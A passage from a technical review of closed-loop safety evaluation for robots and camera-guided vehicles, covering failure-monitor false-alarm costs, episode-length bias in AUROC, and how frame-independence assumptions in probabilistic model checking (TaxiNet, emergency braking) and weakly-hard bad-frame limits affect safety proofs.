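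These rates apply to whole attempts. A typical success lasts 97 steps, with a check every 8 steps. If the checks were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.25% per check would account for the whole 3%.

The developers' usual target was much higher. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set each threshold to give false alarms in 5% of successful attempts in a validation set, but the rates on new attempts differed. The monitor in the table had a rate above 7% on both networks. A monitor that uses OpenVLA-OFT's internal activity averaged 26.5%, while one that measures disagreement between π0.5's possible actions had a rate of 2.3%. At these settings, the monitor in the table added 0.0835 resets per completed OpenVLA-OFT task, an increase of 28%.

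On the main tasks, none of the monitors showed lower overhead than never intervening. Using the recovery script instead of a reset cut the extra overhead by a factor of 3 to 13 but did not establish a benefit. Stopping was sometimes worthwhile for the weakened robots. The largest reduction, 0.043 resets per completed task, came in a setting where 34% of attempts failed.

### Longer attempts look more suspicious

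All 262 failures ran until the 220-step time limit, while successful attempts usually ended much earlier. A score that merely counted the steps separated failures from successes perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. (AUROC is the ranking measure used earlier, for which guessing scores 0.5.)

Length also affects monitors that don't count steps. Evaluators often give each attempt the monitor's highest score during that attempt. A failed OpenVLA-OFT attempt has about 28 checks and a typical success about 12, so if the scores were random, the highest of the 40 would fall in the failed attempt 70% of the time. The monitor that detects a lack of movement had an AUROC of 0.979 over whole attempts. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used only an early part of each attempt, up to a cut-off set separately for each task, its AUROC fell to 0.637.

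Driving data can have the opposite bias. If a collision or fallback ends a drive early, failed drives are shorter and give a monitor fewer chances to raise an alarm. The remedy for either bias is to compare monitors over equal periods that end before the outcome affects the length.

### How far the break-even result applies

The break-even rates are low largely because, in the cost model, a failed attempt needs a reset with or without an alarm, so an alarm saves time but prevents no damage. If each failure instead caused damage worth one reset, and an alarm prevented it, the ideal detector's break-even rate for OpenVLA-OFT would rise from about 3% to 14%. With damage worth ten resets, it would be 57%. Far more false alarms could therefore be acceptable in a car that might hit a pedestrian than in this robot.

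Changing the weight given to time made less difference. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues varied the weight for the time of a typical successful attempt from 0.05 to 0.5 resets, and for OpenVLA-OFT, acting on the lack-of-movement alarm was still worse than ignoring it.

All the experiments ran in simulation, with two networks, four kinds of monitor and two responses available for branching. The main tasks are variations on only ten basic ones, so the results may be less certain than you would expect from the number of attempts. The time limit also affects which failures count as recoverable. In a preliminary test, giving the π0.5 robot a fresh time allowance after each restart changed the classification of 29 of its 55 failures.

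Branching also requires the simulator to restore each state exactly. In 3,000 checks, restarted runs matched the originals. A separate test showed that some branches had not received the same sensor noise as the original attempt, so the researchers had to rerun them.

### What a closed-loop report should state

To let others recompute the counts, a report should give:

- **The response:** what triggers the fallback, how it ends, and the length of any latch or cool-down.
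- **Every alarm:** the times of the monitor's own alarms, including those the vehicle ignored, and the times of the vehicle's responses.
- **Exposure:** time spent driving and time spent stopped, with the length of each trip or attempt.
- **Endings:** how many runs ended in success, harm, a fallback, a human takeover or a time limit, and how many violations were still under way.
- **The comparison:** how the evaluators estimated what would have happened without the response, and how they modelled other road users.
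- **False alarms:** the target rate and the actual rate on new data, with first alarms separate from later ones.
- **Costs:** the assumed costs of harm, interruptions and delay, alongside the counts themselves.

With this information, a reader can weight false alarms and misses differently or merge alarms by a different rule. Testing a different fallback requires new runs, because the log contains only the scenes that followed the original fallback.

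## Frame and episode assumptions in closed-loop safety proofs

A safety proof covers every run that a mathematical model allows, not just the runs carried out in closed-loop tests, so its value depends on how well the model matches reality. For a vehicle that steers by camera, perception is the hardest part to model because nobody can write equations for every image the camera might record, or predict what a network with millions of parameters will output for each one. A common solution is to replace the camera and network in the model with a table of error probabilities.

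### A table in place of the camera

Probabilistic model checking computes the chance that a system ever reaches a bad state. An engineer models the system as a Markov chain, and a program such as PRISM or Storm calculates the probability. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) showed how to build such a chain from a classifier's confusion matrix, which gives the share of images in each true class that the classifier assigns to each possible class.

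In the example, a car must stop just before a stretch of sidewalk if a pedestrian is there, and must not stop if the sidewalk is empty or holds some other object. The car's speed can change by at most one unit per step. For each position and speed, the algorithm goes through the possible labels, finds the controller's response to each, and adds the label's probability to the resulting transition.

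When a pedestrian is present, the classifier reports a pedestrian with probability 10/15, another object with probability 2/15 and an empty sidewalk with probability 3/15. The car slows down for either of the first two labels and speeds up for the third. If it starts at speed 10, it must slow down in nine successive steps and then recognise the pedestrian in the tenth:

- chance of stopping in the right place = (12/15)⁹ × 10/15 = 8.9%

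(The paper prints 0.895, which is ten times too high.)

The multiplication assumes that the classifier labels each step independently of the previous ones. If it kept the same label throughout the approach, with the same overall probabilities, the car would stop correctly in 10/15 of cases, or 67%. Assuming independence makes the car look more dangerous here than assuming persistent errors would, because a single "empty" label is enough to prevent a correct stop. When one timely detection is enough, as in most of the earlier examples, assuming independence makes the system look safer, so the assumption is not always conservative.

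Badithela and colleagues prove that their chain gives the correct probability of meeting the specification. However, they define that probability as a product of one-step probabilities. This definition already assumes independence, so the proof can't show whether it holds.

### TaxiNet and its run-time check

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. From a camera image, the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. The paper's model simplifies these to five positions and three headings, and its error probabilities come from 11,108 images.

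Each control step has four parts:

1. Draw a reported position from the table, given the true position.
2. Draw a reported heading in the same way.
3. Let the controller choose to go straight, turn left or turn right.
4. Move the aircraft.

The aircraft fails if it strays more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. The published tables and controller rules make it possible to follow one failure by hand. This is the quickest way off the right side of the taxiway:

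| True position and heading | Wrong command | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| On the centre line, straight | turn right | 26.6% |
| Right of centre, pointing right | go straight | 19.9% |
| Far right, pointing right | go straight | 17.2% |

The model multiplies the three probabilities, which gives 0.9%. If a common cause such as glare could produce all three errors, their joint probability could be anywhere from 0 to 17.2%. The model also draws the position and heading errors independently. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that a joint table would be more precise.

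They then add a perception monitor that checks each image at run time against rules about neuron values. The rules were extracted from cases where the network was wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image matches a rule, the system discards it and reads the camera again. The system aborts after *M* failed checks in a row. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 pass the check and the other 17.9% fail.

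In the published tables, the network puts the heading in the wrong class in 3,333 images, and the check rejects 1,143 of them. The check also rejects 840 of the 7,775 images with the correct class. As a monitor of heading errors, it therefore has a miss rate of 66% and a false-alarm rate of 11%, although the rules target large errors in the original estimates rather than wrong classes.

The chance that the first *M* readings all fail depends heavily on independence. The last column assumes that a failed check is followed by another with probability 0.9, an illustrative value that nobody has measured for TaxiNet:

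| *M* | Independent readings | Failures persist |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0002 | 0.12 |
| 10 (used in the published code) | 0.00000003 | 0.07 |

Independence is especially doubtful here because the aircraft in the model doesn't move between repeated readings, so the camera photographs the same taxiway from the same place. If shadows or a dirty lens caused the first failure, they will probably still be there for the second reading. Repeated readings help mainly against brief faults, such as a corrupted image.

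Păsăreanu and colleagues take the very small probability of aborting as evidence that the fail-safe mechanism works well. That conclusion isn't justified if failures persist. An abort also ends the run before the aircraft can leave the taxiway, so frequent aborts could improve the calculated safety while making the system much less useful.

The paper explicitly assumes that the distribution of images stays the same over time and that the test set is "constituted of independently drawn samples from this fixed underlying distribution". Even a perfectly representative set of images gives no information about the order in which they appear in operation, so the chain also needs the assumption that each new reading is a fresh draw.

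Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals to account for the limited number of images, but the calculation did not get beyond four steps within a two-hour time limit. The intervals account for uncertainty in the table's probabilities, but not for dependence between successive readings.

### Adding memory to the model

The simplest fix is to make each check depend on the previous one. If 17.9% of checks fail overall and a check fails with probability 0.9 after a failure, then it fails with probability 0.022 after a pass. Recording the last result adds only one bit to the model.

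With *M* = 10, this small change raises the chance of an abort within 30 control steps from about one in a million with independent checks to 27% with the extra bit.

Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues (2021), in *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, model emergency braking with a longer memory of past detection results. A simulated car approaches a stationary obstacle, and its braking controller receives a detection only if at least two of the last three frames contained one. They observe that consecutive detections are correlated, so they make the chance of detection depend on the last three results as well as on the distance to the obstacle, grouped into 10-metre bins.

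These probabilities come from about 180,500 frames in 500 simulated approaches. In a separate set of 300 braking runs, the car crashed 20 times (6.7%). The model gave a higher crash probability than the simulations did, so its estimate was conservative in this test.

An error model that uses only the last three frames captures short runs of errors well but can fail badly for long ones, because three frames are not enough to distinguish a blind detector from one that has missed a few frames by chance. Suppose that a detector is blind throughout 5% of approaches and otherwise misses 30% of frames independently. After three misses in a row, the next frame is a miss with probability 0.76. The model keeps using 0.76 however long the run becomes, so it gives a 0.08% chance of 20 misses in a row, while the true chance is 5%.

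Memory also makes the model larger, since the last three results have eight possible combinations. To speed up the calculation, Cleaveland and colleagues assume that being farther from the obstacle or moving more slowly never makes a car less safe. When the model's rounding allows several next states, they remove the ones that are safer under this assumption.

The assumption usually holds, but not always. In one constructed example, a car that starts 13 metres from the obstacle has a 31.5% chance of stopping safely, compared with 29.6% from 14 metres, because the detector works better at close range. In a small test model, removing states raised the calculated minimum safety from 98.6% to 99.0%, which was slightly too optimistic.

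### One table for each lighting condition

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) address lighting, a longer-lasting cause of errors. They divide the TaxiNet images into bright and dark sets and make a separate table for each. The network estimates the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones.

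The types of error also differ between bright and dark images. When the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight, the network classifies 964 bright images correctly and 44 as showing the aircraft pointing left. For dark images, the counts are 499 and 621. The controller would respond to this error by turning right.

Watson and colleagues model the system in stretches of 20 steps with constant lighting. These are the highest failure probabilities over two stretches if the aircraft starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 0.9:

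| Lighting | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Drawn again in every step | 30.7% |

The last row uses the same mix of bright and dark images as the full dataset. The accuracies imply that about 43% of the images are bright. If 43% of runs were bright throughout and the rest dark throughout, the average failure probability would be about 33%, close to the 30.7%. Redrawing the lighting therefore barely changes the average in this case, but it hides that the system is fairly safe in bright conditions and very unsafe in dark ones. An operator could use the separate figures to restrict the system to bright conditions.

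Engineers rarely know the order of lighting conditions in advance. Watson and colleagues therefore derive a limit that holds for any sequence of *k* stretches:

- chance of failure ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

Here ε is the highest chance of failure in one stretch, given a condition on the possible starting states. The survivors of each stretch must also meet this condition, so the same ε applies to the next stretch. For any mixture of bright and dark stretches, ε is 0.306, and the proven limit on the chance of failure reaches 97% after ten stretches, which is too high to be useful. For bright stretches alone, ε is 0.01, and the limit after ten stretches is 9.6%.

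This method assumes nothing about how long each lighting condition lasts beyond the 20-step minimum, but it still treats the network's errors within each condition as independent draws. To model a reflection that confuses the network for two seconds, it would need a separate condition with its own table. Watson and colleagues say that their probabilities should be taken "with a grain of salt" because the models are highly simplified.

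### Intervals instead of exact probabilities

The tables also contain statistical error because they come from limited data. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) replaces each probability with an interval. A model checker then finds the worst result that any values within the intervals can produce.

One study collected 181,000 frames from 500 simulated approaches to a stationary car and grouped them by distance. For each group, it calculated a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for the success rate in independent trials, then widened the interval to allow for changes in the detection rate within the group.

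Frames from the same approach may not be independent trials. Each approach covered about 210 metres and produced 362 frames, so a 5-metre group contains about nine frames from each run, or 4,300 in total. Suppose that the true detection rate is 50% and the intervals must all be correct at once with 95% confidence:

| How the frames in a group depend on one another | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| All 4,300 frames are independent | ±2.5 percentage points |
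| The nine frames from each run always agree | ±7.2 percentage points |

The real figure is probably between these two, but the published data do not show where. A simple remedy is to keep one randomly chosen frame per run in each group. The 500 remaining frames would be independent if the runs were, so the standard interval would be valid, though wider.

Even if the interval for the detection probability is correct, the model leaves out persistent errors. If the interval is 40% to 60%, the highest chance the model allows of missing nine frames in a row is 0.6⁹, or about 1%. A detector that saw everything in half of all runs and nothing in the other half would have an average detection rate of 50%, within the interval, but a 50% chance of missing all nine frames. The proof by Cleaveland and colleagues treats detection probability as a function of the car's current state, so it doesn't cover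 that detector.

In the method's experimental test, which used one starting distance and one starting speed, the car crashed in 330 of 500 braking runs. For every group width, the model's range contained the whole 95% confidence interval for the true crash rate. A model with exact probabilities never did so, and one without the extra widening did so only for narrow groups. The widening may also have compensated for intervals that were too narrow because of dependent frames.

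The data came from approaches at 6 metres per second, but the braking runs began at 20. At the same frame rate, the faster car moves about three times as far between frames, so its errors may persist for fewer frames. A table of detection rates by distance doesn't show this difference.

### Checking a model in a new environment

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, add a test of whether an interval model still applies when the environment changes. They first build intervals from recorded runs and calculate a lower limit on the chance of a safe run. The resulting guarantee has two probabilities, for example 95% confidence that at least 99% of runs are safe.

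They then collect runs in the new environment. For each state, they count how often each perception output occurs and use Bayesian statistics to estimate the chance that the new probabilities lie within the old intervals. Taking the lowest of these chances is cautious but sensitive to states with little data. They therefore recommend using the median instead, which can be high even if the model is wrong in almost half of the states.

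The model draws a new value for the environment at every time step. Whole runs are independent of one another, but in the model glare or fog can also vary freely between frames within a run.

The counting test can't detect a change in persistence. Suppose the original errors were scattered over 10% of frames in every run. In the new environment, perception works perfectly in nine runs out of ten and fails throughout the tenth. The counts for each state could be identical, so the new environment would pass even though its errors last far longer. Comparing how many consecutive frames the errors last, as well as error counts, would reveal the problem.

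### Limits on the number of bad frames

Another kind of proof assumes a limit on the number of bad frames in a given period instead of using probabilities. Guillem Bernat, Alan Burns and Albert Llamosí introduced the term "weakly hard" in 2001 for real-time systems that can tolerate some missed deadlines. The same idea works for perception, where an (*m*, *k*) constraint allows at most *m* bad frames in any *k* consecutive frames.

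The three sequences below show a limit of two bad frames in any ten:

```
A   .X....X.........X...   allowed
B   ..XX........XX......   allowed
C   ..X...X...X.........   not allowed

X = bad frame   . = good frame
```

Sequences A and C have the same number of bad frames, but C has three within ten frames. Sequence B has more bad frames than C but still meets the constraint. The constraint limits the long-run share of bad frames to *m* ÷ *k* and the number of consecutive bad frames to *m*.

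The definition of a bad frame depends on the proof. It is a perception error for a detector alone, and a monitor miss for a car that brakes whenever its monitor raises an alarm.

A safety proof for the earlier car with 60 metres of visibility is short enough to do by hand. The car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second, brakes as hard as before in every good frame, and coasts in every bad one. This time, we assume the brakes respond immediately.

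1. Braking to a stop takes 33.3 metres and 34 good frames.
2. Each bad frame adds at most 2 metres, the distance the car covers in a tenth of a second at full speed.
3. The car has 26.7 metres to spare, which is enough for 13 bad frames.
4. Thirty-four good frames and 13 bad ones make 47, so the whole stop fits within 50 frames.

The car therefore stops in time if at most 13 frames in any 50 are bad, whether the bad frames are consecutive or scattered and whatever causes them. With 14 bad frames at the start, the car would hit the obstacle at about 4 metres per second.

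Limiting only the length of a run of bad frames would not be enough. A rule that allowed at most 13 consecutive bad frames would permit a repeating pattern of 13 bad frames and one good one, and the car would brake in only one frame out of 14.

### Checking and monitoring the constraint

For more complicated systems, a model checker explores every sequence of good and bad frames that the constraint allows and checks whether any of them leads to harm. It must store the positions of recent bad frames to determine whether the constraint allows the next frame to be good or bad.

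For two bad frames in any 300, the program needs to remember the previous 299 frames. They can contain no bad frames, one or two:

- number of possible memories = 1 + 299 + (299 × 298 ÷ 2) = 44,851

The program needs these roughly 45,000 memories for every state of the vehicle. TaxiNet has 15 combinations of position and heading, so the total is about 670,000 states, which is manageable. But allowing 13 bad frames in any 50 gives about 400 billion possible memories. The number of allowed errors matters much more than the length of the window.

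A looser rule can reduce the number of memory states the model needs. It divides time into fixed blocks of 300 frames and allows two bad frames in each, instead of checking every 300-frame window. The model then tracks only the position within the block and the number of bad frames so far, which takes about 900 memory states. Every sequence that meets the original constraint also meets the block rule, so a safety proof under the block rule also holds under the original constraint. But the block rule allows four bad frames in a row across a block boundary, so the proof may fail even though the system is safe under the original constraint.

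Checking a recording takes much less computation. A program stores the last *k* results and a running total. For each frame, it adds the new result and subtracts the one that has just left the window.

A vehicle can count its monitor's alarms but not the monitor's misses, because bad frames are hard to identify on the road. If the monitor raises no alarm during a 20-frame perception error, the alarm count stays at zero. An online counter can therefore check a limit on alarms without guaranteeing that perception errors stay within the same limit.

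A counter must also trigger the fallback before the limit is exceeded. In the braking example, 13 bad frames at full speed leave 0.7 metres to spare. The fallback must begin braking in the next frame, because the proof no longer applies at the fourteenth bad frame.

### From error patterns to failure rates

A constraint treats all bad frames alike, but their effect depends on the situation. In *The missing link*, Rick Salay and colleagues use the term "hazardous misperception pattern" for a harmful sequence of errors, like the one in the earlier left-turn example. They calculate the rate of such a pattern from the single-frame error rate, using a formula called a linking expression.

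The earlier stopped-car example, in which 14 consecutive missed detections cause a crash, shows how much the choice of expression matters. Suppose that the pattern may occur in at most 1 in 10,000 approaches, and that it must begin in one particular frame:

| Assumption | Linking expression | Highest acceptable miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent frames | *q*¹⁴ | 52% |
| Misses persist with probability 0.9 | *q* × 0.9¹³ | 0.04% |

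The miss rate *q* is the share of frames in which the detector misses the car. If misses are independent from frame to frame, a detector that misses more than half of all frames would be acceptable. If misses persist across frames, the maximum acceptable *q* is more than a thousand times lower. The safety argument therefore needs to limit the persistence of misses as well as *q*.

Fabian Oboril and colleagues at Intel extended this kind of reasoning to the whole vehicle in 2022. Their model connects perception errors to collisions and estimates the mean time between failures for a given driving profile and quality of perception. Engineers can also use it to derive perception requirements from a target for the vehicle.

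A simple calculation of this kind multiplies three quantities:

- collisions per hour = violation episodes per hour × share missed × chance that a missed episode causes a collision

In the running example, there are two violations an hour and the monitor misses 7.5% of them completely. If one missed episode in 1,000 causes a collision, the mean time between collisions is about 6,700 hours. Assuming that misses are independent across frames raises it to about 5 × 10¹⁶ hours. Careful estimates of traffic and crash risk can't compensate for an error that large in the probability of missing a whole episode.

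The last factor, the chance of a collision, may rise with the length of the missed episode, and the causes of long errors may also make driving more dangerous. Heavy rain, for example, can both hide a pedestrian and lengthen the stopping distance. Multiplying averages taken across weather conditions would then underestimate the risk, so the calculation should treat each condition separately before adding the results.

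### What each proof establishes and what data it needs

The two approaches answer different questions:

| | Probabilistic model | Limit on bad frames |
|---|---|---|
| **Conclusion** | the chance of harm is below a stated value | no harm occurs while the limit holds |
| **Dependence between frames** | must be included in the model | may take any form within the limit |
| **Data needed** | error probabilities, including how errors persist | how often whole drives break the limit |
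| **Main weakness** | missing dependence can make the result badly wrong | gives no result when the limit is broken |

A stricter proof does not make a limit more realistic. In the running example, 13% of violations begin with ten missed frames. A proof that assumes this never happens establishes nothing about those cases, though some of them might end safely. The braking proof assumes that the car loses 2 metres for every bad frame, although it would lose much less for a late one at low speed. A probabilistic model can account for both the chance of a safe outcome after ten misses and the smaller loss from a late bad frame.

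Testing can only estimate how often a perception system breaks a limit, not prove that it never will. The estimate assumes that events in separate drives are independent, but makes no assumption about frames within a drive.

If the proof shows that harm can occur only when the limit is broken, then harm from this cause is no more frequent than broken limits. To estimate how often the limit is broken in the braking example, developers would count the approaches in which more than 13 of any 50 frames were bad. They would not need to know why those frames were bad or how the errors depended on one another.

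The drawback is the amount of driving needed. To show with 95% confidence that the limit is broken less than once in 10 million hours, a developer would need about 30 million hours without a violation. The TaxiNet model produces a probability of 3 in 100 million from only 11,108 images. It can do so because it assumes independence between frames; the images alone are not enough evidence for such a low figure. A probabilistic model with measured persistence can still extrapolate beyond the data, but developers should test its predictions of long runs against the longest runs in their recordings.

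Developers can also combine the two approaches in one model, using measured probabilities for ordinary flickering errors and assuming the worst possible timing for rarer, longer errors up to a fixed duration. The resulting limit on the probability of harm would hold for any timing of those longer errors, as Watson and colleagues' limit holds for any order of lighting conditions. Developers would still have to measure how often errors exceed the fixed duration and add those cases to the risk.
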